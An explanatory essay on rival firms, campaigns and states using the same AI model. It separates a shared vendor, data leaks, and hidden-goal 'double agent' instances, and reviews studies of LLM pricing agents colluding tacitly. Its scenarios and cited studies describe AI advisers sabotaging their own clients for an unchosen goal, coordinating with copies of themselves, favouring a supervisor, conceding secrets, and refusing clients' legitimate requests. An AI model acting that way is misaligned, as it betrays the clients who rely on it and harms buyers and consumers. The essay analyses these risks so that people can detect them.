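# When Rivals Use the Same AI: Shared Vendor or Coordinated Double Agent

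## Two explanations for one AI on both sides of a contest

Companies, political campaigns and governments now take advice from general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies supply the strongest models, so opponents in a contest can easily end up using the same one. Usually this just means they chose the same vendor, as competitors also do with accounting software. But they would also be using the same model if it were steering each of them toward a goal that neither had chosen.

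Two firms, A and B, are submitting sealed bids for a construction contract, which will go to the qualified bidder with the lowest price. Each firm uses its own copy of the same commercial model as an adviser and has given it cost estimates, suppliers' quotes and the lowest price the firm would accept. A week before the deadline, a manager at A learns that B uses the model too. She will probably ask whether B can now find out A's price. A more suspicious colleague might ask whose side the adviser is on. B's managers would have the same worries about A. A firm that confirms its figures are safe has still learned nothing about the adviser's loyalty.

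The public body that opens the bids also has reason to care, because two firms that took the same model's advice could submit bids that look rigged without having communicated. A checklist of signs of bid-rigging from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, includes different bids with identical cost estimates for certain items, or identical terms on matters like insurance and warranties.

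### What A and B have in common

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The vendor, the company that supplies the model, trains it by adjusting the weights over a huge number of examples until the outputs score well. The weights then normally stay fixed while customers use the model. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and conversation, and its client is the firm, campaign or state it is meant to act for. An instance's context is everything it can see while it works, including its instructions, documents and the conversation so far. When A's instance answers a question about steel prices, the answer depends on both the weights and A's context, and B's instance shares only the weights.

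Two instances of the same model normally have no access to each other's information, because A's cost estimates go only into the context of the instance A is using and don't change the weights the two instances share.

Some products, however, add persistent memory, meaning notes or records that an instance can read in later sessions. A careless or deliberate set-up could let several instances read the same store. A vendor may also train its next model on what clients typed into the current one. Katie Harbath, who writes the newsletter Anchor Change, warned campaigns in 2026 that vendors often train on what customers type into consumer versions of these products, but not on what they type into enterprise versions.

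Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) distinguishes the individual conversational instance from the model as a whole, where all conversations running on the same weights count as one individual. *The Artificial Self* likewise allows several coherent ways to draw the boundary around whatever a person is talking to. Everyday speech blurs these distinctions. The manager at A means the instance when she says "our AI", but her colleague may well mean the model when he asks whose side it is on.

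### Documented cases

A and B are invented, and there is no documented pair of named rival firms to use in their place here. The nearest evidence comes from the bid-writing trade. *Using Generative AI in RFP Writing* (2025), by The Bid Lab, a consultancy that works on responses to requests for proposals, describes several bidders who prompt similar tools for the same tender and get interchangeable answers. In *The Nightmares of AI in Federal Proposal Writing*, Sipus claims that many American federal contractors submit nearly identical proposals. He works for AutogenAI, which sells specialized proposal software as a solution. "Similar tools" also need not mean the same model. Rival firms that use the same model very probably exist, but these accounts do not establish a case.

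The evidence on opposing campaigns is better. In May 2026, Harbath and three other newsletter authors and consultants surveyed 68 campaign professionals. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, published by Campaigns & Elections, reports that the shares of Republicans and Democrats were roughly equal. Most respondents in both parties used Anthropic's Claude (82% of the Democrats and 58% of the Republicans), while 43% of the Democrats and 74% of the Republicans used OpenAI's ChatGPT. Campaigns & Elections presents these percentages as people's preferred or most used model, but the two Republican figures add up to 132%, so they must count every tool a person uses, as Anchor Change describes them.

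That does not show two opponents in one race using the same AI, since the published results do not match respondents to contests, and 68 volunteers is a small sample. Some tools are also used mostly by one party. Of 18 people who used Grok, Elon Musk's competitor to ChatGPT, 14 were Republicans and one was a Democrat. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini.

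Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an actual incident involving rival states. In an operation detected in mid-September 2025, attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly thirty targets, including government agencies. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its investigators then used Claude to analyze the data from the attack, so the attackers and the investigators both used the same vendor's AI.

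The US government also used Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department and other national security agencies used the model extensively, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it during the strikes on Iran. By then the company and the department were in open dispute because Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On March 4 Anthropic received a letter from the department designating it a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would challenge the designation in court. Hostile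 states seem to have kept using Claude regardless, since Anthropic (2026), in its September threat report, counts suspected state-sponsored groups among those that had used it for cyber operations over the previous six months.

The two sides' models still match less closely than "the same AI" suggests. Amodei mentions custom models for national security customers, so American agencies and Chinese hackers may have used models from the same family with different weights. The hackers were also hardly ordinary customers. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that governments place few restrictions on access to American models abroad or to Chinese models in the United States. Vendors' own rules can be stricter. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China.

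In an older case, neither side needed a vendor to run the model. Fortune (2024) noted that Meta was opening Llama to American military contractors only days after Reuters had reported that Chinese military-linked researchers had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on a year-old version of it. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so each side could run its own copy on its own machines without Meta seeing either.

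How much of this overlap survives is unclear. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, published in June 2025 in the same week that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract for OpenAI, lists Meta's and OpenAI's models among those that China's intelligence services were thought to use. It also says Chinese agencies appeared to be moving quickly to DeepSeek, a domestic model. American models can still influence Chinese ones through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found the practice widespread in military research. In one paper, members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, summarize software code, then trained a domestic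 model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. The domestic model descends from an American one in a sense, but its users are not running an American model.

### What "the same AI" can mean

A forum post on AI safety, *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, distinguishes several senses in which two actions can come from the same AI. In practice, two actions can come from the same AI in one sense but not in another, and some of these senses matter much more to rivals than others.

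If A and B bought the identical product, their models certainly have the same weights. The post distinguishes two kinds of sameness here. Two models have the same pretraining identity if they came from one pretraining run, the long first stage of training, and the same parameter identity only if every weight matches. If A pays for extra training on its own past bids, its model still has the same pretraining identity as B's but no longer the same parameter identity. The shared pretraining still matters, because models with a common training history are more likely to have the same defects, including similar unwanted goals, and may more easily find signals that both recognize. A distilled model shares neither identity with its teacher, although it learned from the teacher's outputs.

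What an instance can know about the other side depends on its context and memory. A and B have separate contexts, and each should have its own memory. *Different senses* gives special weight to memory when an AI isn't trained during use, because a memory bank is then the main or only place where its knowledge and plans can develop over time. If A's and B's instances can read the same memory bank, they are in practice much closer to one adviser with two clients.

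Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads text. In today's usual designs, two outputs share activations if the same model produced them and their contexts open with the same text. The post gives the example of a model that writes code and later, in the same context, reviews that code for security flaws. If the shared activations held a signal to misbehave, it would be present during both jobs. Adding a new instruction at the very top of the context before the review would change the activations. If the vendor opens every client's context with the same standing instructions, A's and B's instances would have matching activations over that opening text. Those activations could carry something the vendor had put there, but not A's price, which appears later and only in A's context.

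Reward is the score that training pushes the model to raise. In the post's example, one model plays red, blue and green in a game, and its trainers update each color's moves on that color's reward alone, so red's moves get no direct incentive to help green. Since all three play within one context, the model's computation may still come to serve all of them unless the trainers block that. A client would want an adviser trained this way, with each side's advice scored on that side's result. Two instances that solve parts of one math problem and get a single score for the combined answer instead learn to help each other. Nobody scores A's and B's instances jointly on the outcome of the tender, but past training on joint scores would still bear on the colleague's question, because it is one way a model could come to serve a goal common to both sides.

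Two instances can also be the same in their training role, meaning the kind of training task their context resembles. Debaters trained in symmetrical positions tend to act alike, but a judge trained on different incentives may act differently, even with identical weights. A's and B's instances are both bid advisers, so they should reason alike. The post leaves open how much this sense matters. A comment under it raises the question of whether an AI treats another AI as itself and cooperates accordingly, which is a matter of behavior that facts about shared files can't settle.

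### Two questions, four cases

For rivals, the different senses of "the same AI" reduce to two questions, and knowing that the instances have identical weights doesn't settle either one. The first is whether the instances have a common goal, meaning an outcome that instances on both sides pursue and that neither client set. The second is whether there is a link between them, meaning anything that lets one instance fit its acts to those of the instance opposite. A link could be shared memory, messages, or a reliable guess at what a copy will do. The guess is the hardest to detect, because no data move and no log would record it.

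| | No link | Link |
|---|---|---|
| **No common goal** | Ordinary shared supply | Leak |
| **Common goal** | Unlinked disloyalty | Coordinated double agent |

Suppose A's costs are $40 million and B's are $41 million. If the model has a hidden goal, suppose it is to sell one particular supplier's steel. We set aside for now how such a goal might get into a model, whether from the vendor, an intruder or an accident of training.

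In the case of *ordinary shared supply*, both instances recommend adding 10% to costs. A bids $44 million, B bids $45.1 million, and A wins. The mark-ups match because both instances had the same training, and neither has any information about the other side.

In a *leak*, A's price turns up in a memory that B's instance can read. B's instance recommends $43.9 million, and B wins. The leak harms A, even though B's instance served only B.

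In *unlinked disloyalty*, each instance talks its client into buying the supplier's steel although a cheaper mill sells the same grade. A's instance would have done the same if B had used another model or had not bid.

In the *coordinated double agent* case, A's managers refuse the supplier and B's accept it, and A's instance learns of this over the link. It persuades A to bid $46 million, so B wins at $45.1 million and the supplier gets its order. The buyer pays $1.1 million more than A would otherwise have bid. A disloyal instance with no link might also have ruined A's bid, but it couldn't have known that this would help the supplier.

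A's managers can see very little of this. They know that B uses the same model and, once the buyer opens the bids, who won. A narrow loss at $43.9 million could have come from either a leak or a competitor that worked out a lower price on its own.

They still need to work out which case they are in, because each needs a different remedy. The remedy for a leak is to separate the data, with no common memory, separate accounts, and a contract that forbids training on the client's text. None of that helps against unlinked disloyalty, since each instance does its damage with its own client's information. A would need a different model, probably from a different pretraining run, because another model from the same run might have the same goal even after retraining. With a coordinated double agent, cutting the link stops the coordination but leaves two disloyal advisers in place, so the model has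 to be replaced as well. Ordinary shared supply may need no remedy because it involves no betrayal, though a firm that dislikes getting the same advice as its competitor can switch to another vendor.

Replacing a model also takes a lot of time and work. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Olson reported that removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months because it was so deeply embedded. A firm that switches models over what was really a leak takes on that kind of work, and if the leak came from a document store that both firms' advisers could read, it will continue with the new model.

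## What a shared vendor produces without any plot

A's managers can recognize a double agent only if they know what two ordinary copies of one model do when they advise opposite sides. The copies will often give the same advice. In some markets they will also push prices up, which benefits both clients, even though they exchange no private messages and each works only for the goal its client set.

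### Why two copies agree

Suppose A and B keep asking their advisers whether to hold firm on price or offer a discount. On each question the model has a leaning, written θ, which is the probability that an instance recommends holding firm. The two instances run separately, so anyone who already knows θ learns nothing more about the advice to B by seeing the advice to A. If a is the advice to A and b is the advice to B, then

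P(a, b | θ) = P(a | θ) × P(b | θ)

Given the model's leaning, the chance of any pair of answers is the chance of one times the chance of the other, as with two rolls of the same loaded die.

Across many questions, though, the two instances' answers are strongly correlated. Suppose the model recommends holding firm 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. On a question from the first half, both instances recommend holding firm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both recommend a discount with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. The other half gives the same total with the answers swapped. Each instance recommends holding firm half the time overall, so if their answers were independent across the whole set, they would agree only 50% of the time. All of the extra agreement comes from a common cause, their shared training, which makes the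 instances act alike without either influencing the other.

An agreement rate of 82% would therefore not indicate a link between A's and B's advisers. An investigator would need to know how often two copies with no contact agree on the same questions, and that varies a lot between models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four commercial models set prices for simulated firms whose product cost 1.00 to make. In the first round, the agents had no price history and no way to communicate. All 220 agents running a small Gemini model opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 running a small Claude model opened at exactly 2.50, even though Lee left the vendors' normal randomness switched on. The agents running a small GPT model varied much more, with an average opening price of 1.87 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

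Lee's opening prices show that two copies of the same model can produce bids that match to the cent with no contact. A buyer who opened two such bids would probably suspect bid-rigging, and the OECD's checklist would support the suspicion. In a real tender, A's and B's private cost estimates would make the advice they receive less similar, while the tender documents that both firms paste in would make it more similar. A fair baseline would therefore use unconnected instances with the same public documents and different private ones.

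### How retraining could raise prices

Matching advice is a bigger problem for customers when it is about price. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes mathematically what could happen over time in a duopoly, a market with two sellers, if both use the same AI model. In each round, each seller chooses a high or a low price. Their profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how profitable the high price is. The table gives seller 1's profit first, with the values for r = 1.5 in brackets.

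| | Seller 2 charges high | Seller 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges high** | 2r, 2r (3, 3) | r, 2 + r (1.5, 3.5) |
| **Seller 1 charges low** | 2 + r, r (3.5, 1.5) | 2, 2 (2, 2) |

A seller earns 2 − r more in a given round by charging the low price, or 0.5 more when r is 1.5, whatever the other seller does. But both sellers earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one.

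Cao and Hu assume that both sellers follow the model's recommendations, and they describe the model by two quantities. Its propensity, from 0 to 1, is how strongly it favors the high price. Its output fidelity, from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1, is the probability that its recommendation matches the price it favors. Sellers want consistent, reproducible prices, so they tend to raise fidelity by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's outputs, at or near zero.

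After each batch of rounds, the vendor retrains the model on the results. The propensity goes up if high-price recommendations earned more than low-price ones, and down otherwise.

A worked example, simpler than Cao and Hu's analysis, shows why fidelity matters. Let r be 1.5, and suppose that in each round the model favors the high price with probability one half. Each seller's recommendation then matches the favored price with probability 0.9. The two sellers get the same recommendation 82% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. A seller told to charge the high price usually faces a rival with the same advice, and earns 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73 on average. A seller told to charge the low price usually faces another low-priced seller, and earns 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 2.27 on average. Because the high-price recommendation earns more, retraining raises the model's propensity to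 favor the high price.

With a fidelity of 0.7, the sellers match only 58% of the time. High recommendations now earn 2.37 and low ones 2.63, so retraining lowers the propensity to recommend high. The two earn the same at a fidelity of about 0.79.

At high fidelity, retraining favors the high price, which is bad for competition. Either seller could still earn more by undercutting alone, but the records mostly show both sellers setting the same price, and in those rounds the high price looks more profitable.

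Cao and Hu show that below a critical level of fidelity, the model ends up recommending low prices whatever its initial propensity. Above that level, low prices and high prices are both stable, and the initial propensity decides which one the market reaches. Low prices can survive above the threshold because a model that hardly ever favors the high price will recommend it mainly by mistake. The rival probably doesn't get the same mistaken advice, so the high-priced seller loses out and retraining pushes the propensity down again. In their example with a fidelity of 0.9, a propensity that starts below about 8% falls toward zero, and one that starts higher ends up at about 92%.

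It stops short of 100% because of the opposite mistake. Once the model nearly always favors the high price, a firm that gets a stray low recommendation usually faces a rival charging the high price, and earns 3.5. Cao and Hu point out that these occasional low prices also make the pattern harder for an outsider to detect. With perfect fidelity there are no stray recommendations, and any starting propensity strictly between 0 and 1 leads to high prices all the time.

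Chance also matters because a vendor retrains on a limited number of rounds, and two identical models can develop differently depending on what happens in those rounds. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√b, where b is the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. Cao and Hu argue that vendors in effect use large batches because they typically release updates every 6 to 12 months. Large batches make high prices more likely if the initial propensity is already in the region that leads to them.

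This theoretical result depends largely on two assumptions, that sellers follow the advice and that the vendor learns from both sellers' results. Enterprise products would often fail to meet the second, but consumer products are more likely to meet it. Cao and Hu note that Google enables by default a Gemini setting that lets it train on conversations, and that xAI has offered developers $150 a month in credits for sharing their data. A vendor that retrained on both firms' results would also slowly leak information between them, because A's experience would help shape the weights that advise B, even though B's instance could not read A's price.

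In June 2026 Cao and Hu revised the paper under the title *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*. They add in the new abstract that the market moves toward competition if sellers use different AI providers, follow the recommendations less closely or receive noisier ones. But changing vendors may not entirely remove the common cause. Cao and Hu point out in their first version that vendors train on largely overlapping public texts, including business books that explain why coordinated pricing is profitable, and that companies distill leading models into smaller ones.

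### Why rivals might want the same mistakes

Cao and Hu's sellers arrive at high prices by accident. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked whether firms might choose similar algorithms because the similarity itself is profitable.

In Jo and colleagues' model, two firms sell the same product, and each decides whether to offer a particular customer the full price or a discount. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict which customers would pay the full price, and the predictions are sometimes wrong. Jo and colleagues use "correlation" to mean how often the two algorithms make the same mistakes. They don't count agreement that occurs because both algorithms are right, which is common when both are accurate.

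Suppose a sale at full price earns a profit of 2 and a discounted sale earns 1. If a customer would pay the full price and both firms charge it, one of them earns 2. If one firm offers her a discount by mistake, it will probably make the sale and earn only 1. The firms therefore do better together when they treat such customers alike. The opposite is true for customers who would pay only the discounted price. If just one firm wrongly quotes the full price, the other still makes the sale, but if both do, neither does.

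Which effect is larger depends on how carefully customers shop around. Let σ be the probability that a customer who could pay either price buys at the higher one when the firms' offers differ. Jo and colleagues show that more correlation benefits the firms when σ is below

σ* = (Rs − 1) / (2s(R − 1))

where R is the ratio of the two profits and s is the share of customers willing to pay the full price. If R is 2 and s is 75%, σ* is one third. Firms whose customers nearly always find the cheaper offer would then gain from matching errors, because undercutting costs them the most. Firms with less careful customers would do better with independent algorithms.

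Jo and colleagues find that consumer welfare falls as the algorithms' predictions become more correlated, as long as both firms follow them. They also find that a firm will sometimes turn down the most accurate algorithm for one that is closer to its competitor's. B might therefore want A's vendor for a reason unrelated to quality. B would be making that choice on its own because it expects to profit. Whether a court would treat the choice as evidence of an agreement is a separate question.

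### When each side can see the other's prices

Competitors who meet repeatedly can also keep prices high through tacit coordination, in which they settle on mutually profitable conduct by watching each other's public moves, without any agreement or private messages.

Cao and Hu's profit table can show how this works, this time without any retraining. Suppose each seller charges the high price as long as the other does, and switches permanently to the low price if the other ever undercuts. With r = 1.5, a seller who keeps to the high price earns 3 in every round. One who undercuts earns 3.5 once and 2 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on a profit one round away compared with the same profit now. Keeping the high price is then the better choice if

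3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3.5 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least one third. Patient sellers can hold the high price without saying anything to each other. Impatient ones take the extra 0.5 and accept the price war.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was an early test of whether AI agents would do something like this. Two agents, each running GPT-4, set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its production cost, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price.

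The agents could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues did not tell them how demand worked, that the competitor was a computer, or that it ran the same model. OpenAI did not train on the queries, which rules out the kind of retraining loop that Cao and Hu describe.

Both versions of the instructions told the agent that its top priority was to maximize the firm's long-run profit. One added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each version and measured the results over the last 50 periods.

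In this market, where the production cost is 1.00, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which one owner of both firms would charge, is about 1.93. Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level. The version that stressed profitability led to much higher prices than the other, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

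The price records also look like tacit coordination. On average, agents followed the competitor's price cuts and increases with their own, and the response faded over several periods. The pattern was stronger in the high-price version. Planting a sentence about avoiding a price war in an agent's written notes made it charge more, which also suggests coordination.

Those experiments used a model that is now old, but in the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the result also holds with GPT-5.2, with firms that use different pricing agents, and in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. The auctions are closest to A and B's situation, since a sealed-bid tender is a first-price auction in which the lowest bid wins. The advisers would have no history to respond to in a single tender, but they would in a series of tenders with published results.

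How far prices rise depends on the model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The profit-focused instructions again led to higher prices than the other version. With them, 76% of runs ended above the competitive level, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly level. The average price under the other version was below the competitive level.

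A public price lets each agent respond to the other, but it doesn't count as a link between them because A and B could respond to it without a common vendor. Any competitor in the market can do the same, including one that relies on a human manager or another vendor's model.

### Do matching models raise prices more?

Both agents in Fish and colleagues' main experiment ran GPT-4, so that experiment alone can't show whether using the same model mattered. A firm might find it easier to predict a rival that reacts as it does. If so, two copies of one model should be better at keeping prices high than two different models.

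Lee tested this with markets of four firms. In some, all four firms used the same model. In others, two firms used one model and two used another, and in one, each firm used a different model. He ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The models were the cheapest that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In the results below, 0% means firms earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit.

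| Models in the market | Result | Average for the single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | |
| Gemini only | 72% | |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | |
| GPT only | −15% | |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

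Which model the firms used made a much clearer difference than whether they all used the same one. Firms in Claude and Gemini markets were highly profitable, while firms in GPT markets earned less than the competitive profit. The GPT agents earned less because they overpriced, not because they competed harder. Their average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price of 2.05 in this four-firm market, and it drove customers away.

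The mixed markets together reached 31% and the single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every two-model mixture with Gemini scored higher than the average of its parts, and every one without Gemini scored lower, but these individual effects are uncertain because each mixture had only 20 runs. Lee calls the market with all four models significantly less collusive than the single-model average (p = 0.017). Correcting for the seven mixtures tested raises the p-value to 0.117, which would not normally count as significant.

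Lee also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. The researchers compared three pairs of firms using the same model with three pairs using models from different vendors, and found broadly similar levels of collusion. Neither study supports the idea that matching models generally raise prices more than mixed ones.

This doesn't refute Cao and Hu, whose mechanism needs a vendor that retrains on both sellers' results. Lee's agents had fixed weights and could see every competitor's price, so two different models could still coordinate through those prices. But the result does mean that high prices among firms with the same vendor can't be attributed to the vendor without a comparison with firms that use different ones.

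Other differences between firms seem to matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied them one at a time using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. One was patience, which they set through the time horizon in each agent's instructions. Two patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level, a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised them only 10%, and two short-sighted agents had almost no effect. This is consistent with tacit coordination, because a firm that doesn't care about later rounds has little reason to fear a price war.

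When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, the increase also fell, from 22% to 7%, presumably because an agent can't respond to an undercut it can't see. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, an older kind of algorithm that finds prices by trial and error, left prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But replacing one firm's model with a smaller version of it barely lowered prices. A large and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 still reached 21%, with the larger one setting the price and the smaller one following.

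The number of firms had a less regular effect. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, a larger increase than two agents produced, although they took longer to do so. Four raised them by 11% and five by 3%.

How a firm sets up its agent can even decide whether prices rise at all. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets all the customers, which normally drives prices down to about production cost. Agents that set a new price every period after reading the full price history, including the competitor's prices, kept prices well above that level. In another set-up, the agents saw only a summary of their own past profits and, every 25 periods, produced a list of prices with a probability for each. When both sellers used this second set-up, prices moved toward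 the competitive level, so an investigator could not have predicted either result just from knowing which model the firms had bought.

These are all simulations with simple demand rules, and there is no comparable study of rival firms using language models in a real market. The nearest field evidence comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations. Cao and Hu cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues in which margins rose by 28% when both stations in a local duopoly adopted such software. Lee notes that the study found no rise when only one station did. This supports the idea that automated pricing on both sides can raise prices, but it doesn't show whether both stations must use the same software for this to happen.

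### Who gains and who pays

In the pricing experiments, each agent's job was to increase its own firm's profit. When prices rose toward the monopoly level, both firms earned more and their customers paid more. A double agent also works on both sides of the market, but it sacrifices a client's interests to a goal the client never set.

A and B ordinarily used a mark-up of 10%. Suppose they compete in repeated tenders, the buyer publishes the results, and both advisers gradually settle on 20%. A, with costs of $40 million, now bids $48 million, and B, with costs of $41 million, bids $49.2 million. A still wins, but it earns $8 million instead of $4 million, and the buyer pays the extra $4 million. B benefits in the same way on contracts where its costs are lower than A's.

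In the double-agent case, A's adviser lost it a contract that would have earned $4 million. The buyer overpaid by $1.1 million, much less than it overpays when both advisers serve their own clients and settle on a 20% mark-up. The harm to the buyer therefore doesn't show whether an adviser has betrayed its client. Competition authorities may have good reason to pursue the mark-up case, but A's managers have no reason to think that their adviser was working for someone else in that case.

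Garra's experiments offer some evidence that such agents respond to their own firms' interests. When he added a simulated regulator that made firms pay expected damages for overcharging, prices under the profit-focused instructions fell close to the competitive level. Merely adding a warning to the instructions reduced prices by less. An agent raising prices for some outside purpose would have had less reason to stop when its own firm had to pay damages.

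A's managers also can't treat their own losses as proof of betrayal, because two copies of one model can hurt both clients by accident. If the earlier hold-firm questions came from negotiations between A and B, both sides would hold firm 41% of the time, compared with 25% if their advisers were independent, and each extra deadlock would hurt both. In Lee's experiment, 4 of the 20 markets made up entirely of Gemini agents got stuck at the opening price of 3.00. That was so far above the monopoly price that every firm earned less than half the competitive profit.

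*The Symmetry Trap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, analyzes games in which the players do best by acting differently. In one, Hawk-Dove, two players each decide whether to fight over a prize or give way. The best outcome is for only one to fight, but nothing gives different roles to agents that start identical and learn in the same way. They settle on choosing at random, so sometimes both fight. Small differences between the agents are not enough to fix this.

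Firms that get the same advice may still be able to act on it differently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use one algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so they have a reason not to pursue the same top-ranked candidate, and the paper predicts that they will use the algorithm's rankings in different ways. A and B could do the same once they know that they share an adviser, for instance by bidding for different contracts.

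One client can also do worse than another even when no one has favored its rival. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to keep prices highest, while DeepSeek and Claude agents charged slightly less and took a larger share of the profit. A firm using Gemini could see its competitors benefit from its high prices and wrongly conclude that its agent was working for them.

These accidental losses come from how the models behave in a particular kind of market, so they should occur whether or not an outsider stands to benefit. If A's adviser is a double agent for the steel supplier, A's unexplained losses should instead cluster in tenders where A refused the supplier's steel and B accepted it.

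## A common goal that neither client chose

Advisers on both sides can work for the steel supplier only if they pursue the same result. Being copies of one model doesn't guarantee that, because training can give them identically worded goals that conflict.

### Goals about "my client" and goals about the outcome

Suppose training has left the model with the goal "make my client win". Every instance has the same goal, but "my client" refers to A in one conversation and to B in the other. Philosophers call a goal like this agent-relative, because its meaning depends on who holds it. Now suppose the goal is instead "let the contract go to whichever firm will hand more work to AI". This goal favors the same firm in both conversations.

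Say B plans to use AI for much of its site planning and A plans to use hardly any. Their costs are still $41 million and $40 million, and each adviser can recommend a mark-up of 10% or 15%. In the table, an instance scores 1 if the result meets its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The score for A's instance comes first.

| A's bid | B's bid | Winner | "Make my client win" | "Let the firm that uses more AI win" |
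|---|---|---|---|---|
| $44m | $45.1m | A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $44m | $47.15m | A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $46m | $45.1m | B | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $46m | $47.15m | A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each instance's goal is "make my client win", the two are in ordinary competition, because one succeeds only when the other fails. A's instance should recommend $44 million, which wins whatever B does, and B's should recommend $45.1 million, which wins only if A overprices.

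When both instances have the goal about AI, their scores are equal in every row, and only one row meets that goal. That row requires A's adviser to overprice while B's adviser bids normally. B's managers would get good advice and have no reason to complain.

A's instance needs some idea of B's plans before it can act on this goal, because the goal depends on how the two firms compare. Without a link to B's instance, it could still guess. If A uses less AI than most bidders, its rival probably uses more, so spoiling A's bid would serve the goal on average. Clients that use little AI would then get worse advice whoever they were bidding against. The steel supplier's goal is easier to pursue because each instance can promote the steel without knowing anything about the other firm.

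Experiments suggest that a model normally takes the side its context assigns. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play the representatives of three rival groups and told each to earn as much as it could for its group. One representative requested a plan, a second chose which plan to propose, and all three voted on it. If any representative voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Of the 120 offers in the main experiment, 37 helped every group, and all three representatives approved them. The other 83 would have made one group lose points, and that group's representative voted no every time. The representatives therefore opposed each other even though they shared the same weights. But the groups were playing for points, so the model had little reason to favor a particular result, and the game was unlikely to expose a hidden goal.

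An instance can also serve the person it reports to at the expense of the organization. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) gave eight models the same facts about an investment at a fictional company, but varied two sentences that made the model answerable to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the chief executive was about to miss a bonus that lower spending would secure, models reporting to him increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. That difference is modest and statistically borderline (p = 0.065), and only five of the eight models showed a significant effect when reporting to the chief executive. In a follow-up with four models, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive. No firm would want this from its adviser,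 but it doesn't create a common goal, because the instances at A and B would favor different bosses.

Other failures of loyalty also don't require a common goal. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that acted for a client while someone on the other side pressed for concessions and for secrets, such as a car seller's lowest price. Nine models caused harm in fewer than 20% of cases. Three caused harm in more than half, almost entirely by refusing their own client's legitimate requests. Li has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle disputes for customers. Li and Shi trace the concessions to a habit of deferring to whoever is speaking, which the models learned in training. Two copies with that habit would each give way to the other, which could hurt both clients without helping any third party.

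### A loyalty that someone planted

A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organization. It could easily give both clients' instances a common goal, because the beneficiary is the same in every instance. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, names hostile states and executives at AI companies among the possible beneficiaries. It describes loyalties that a vendor documents openly as less concerning, since public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with them.

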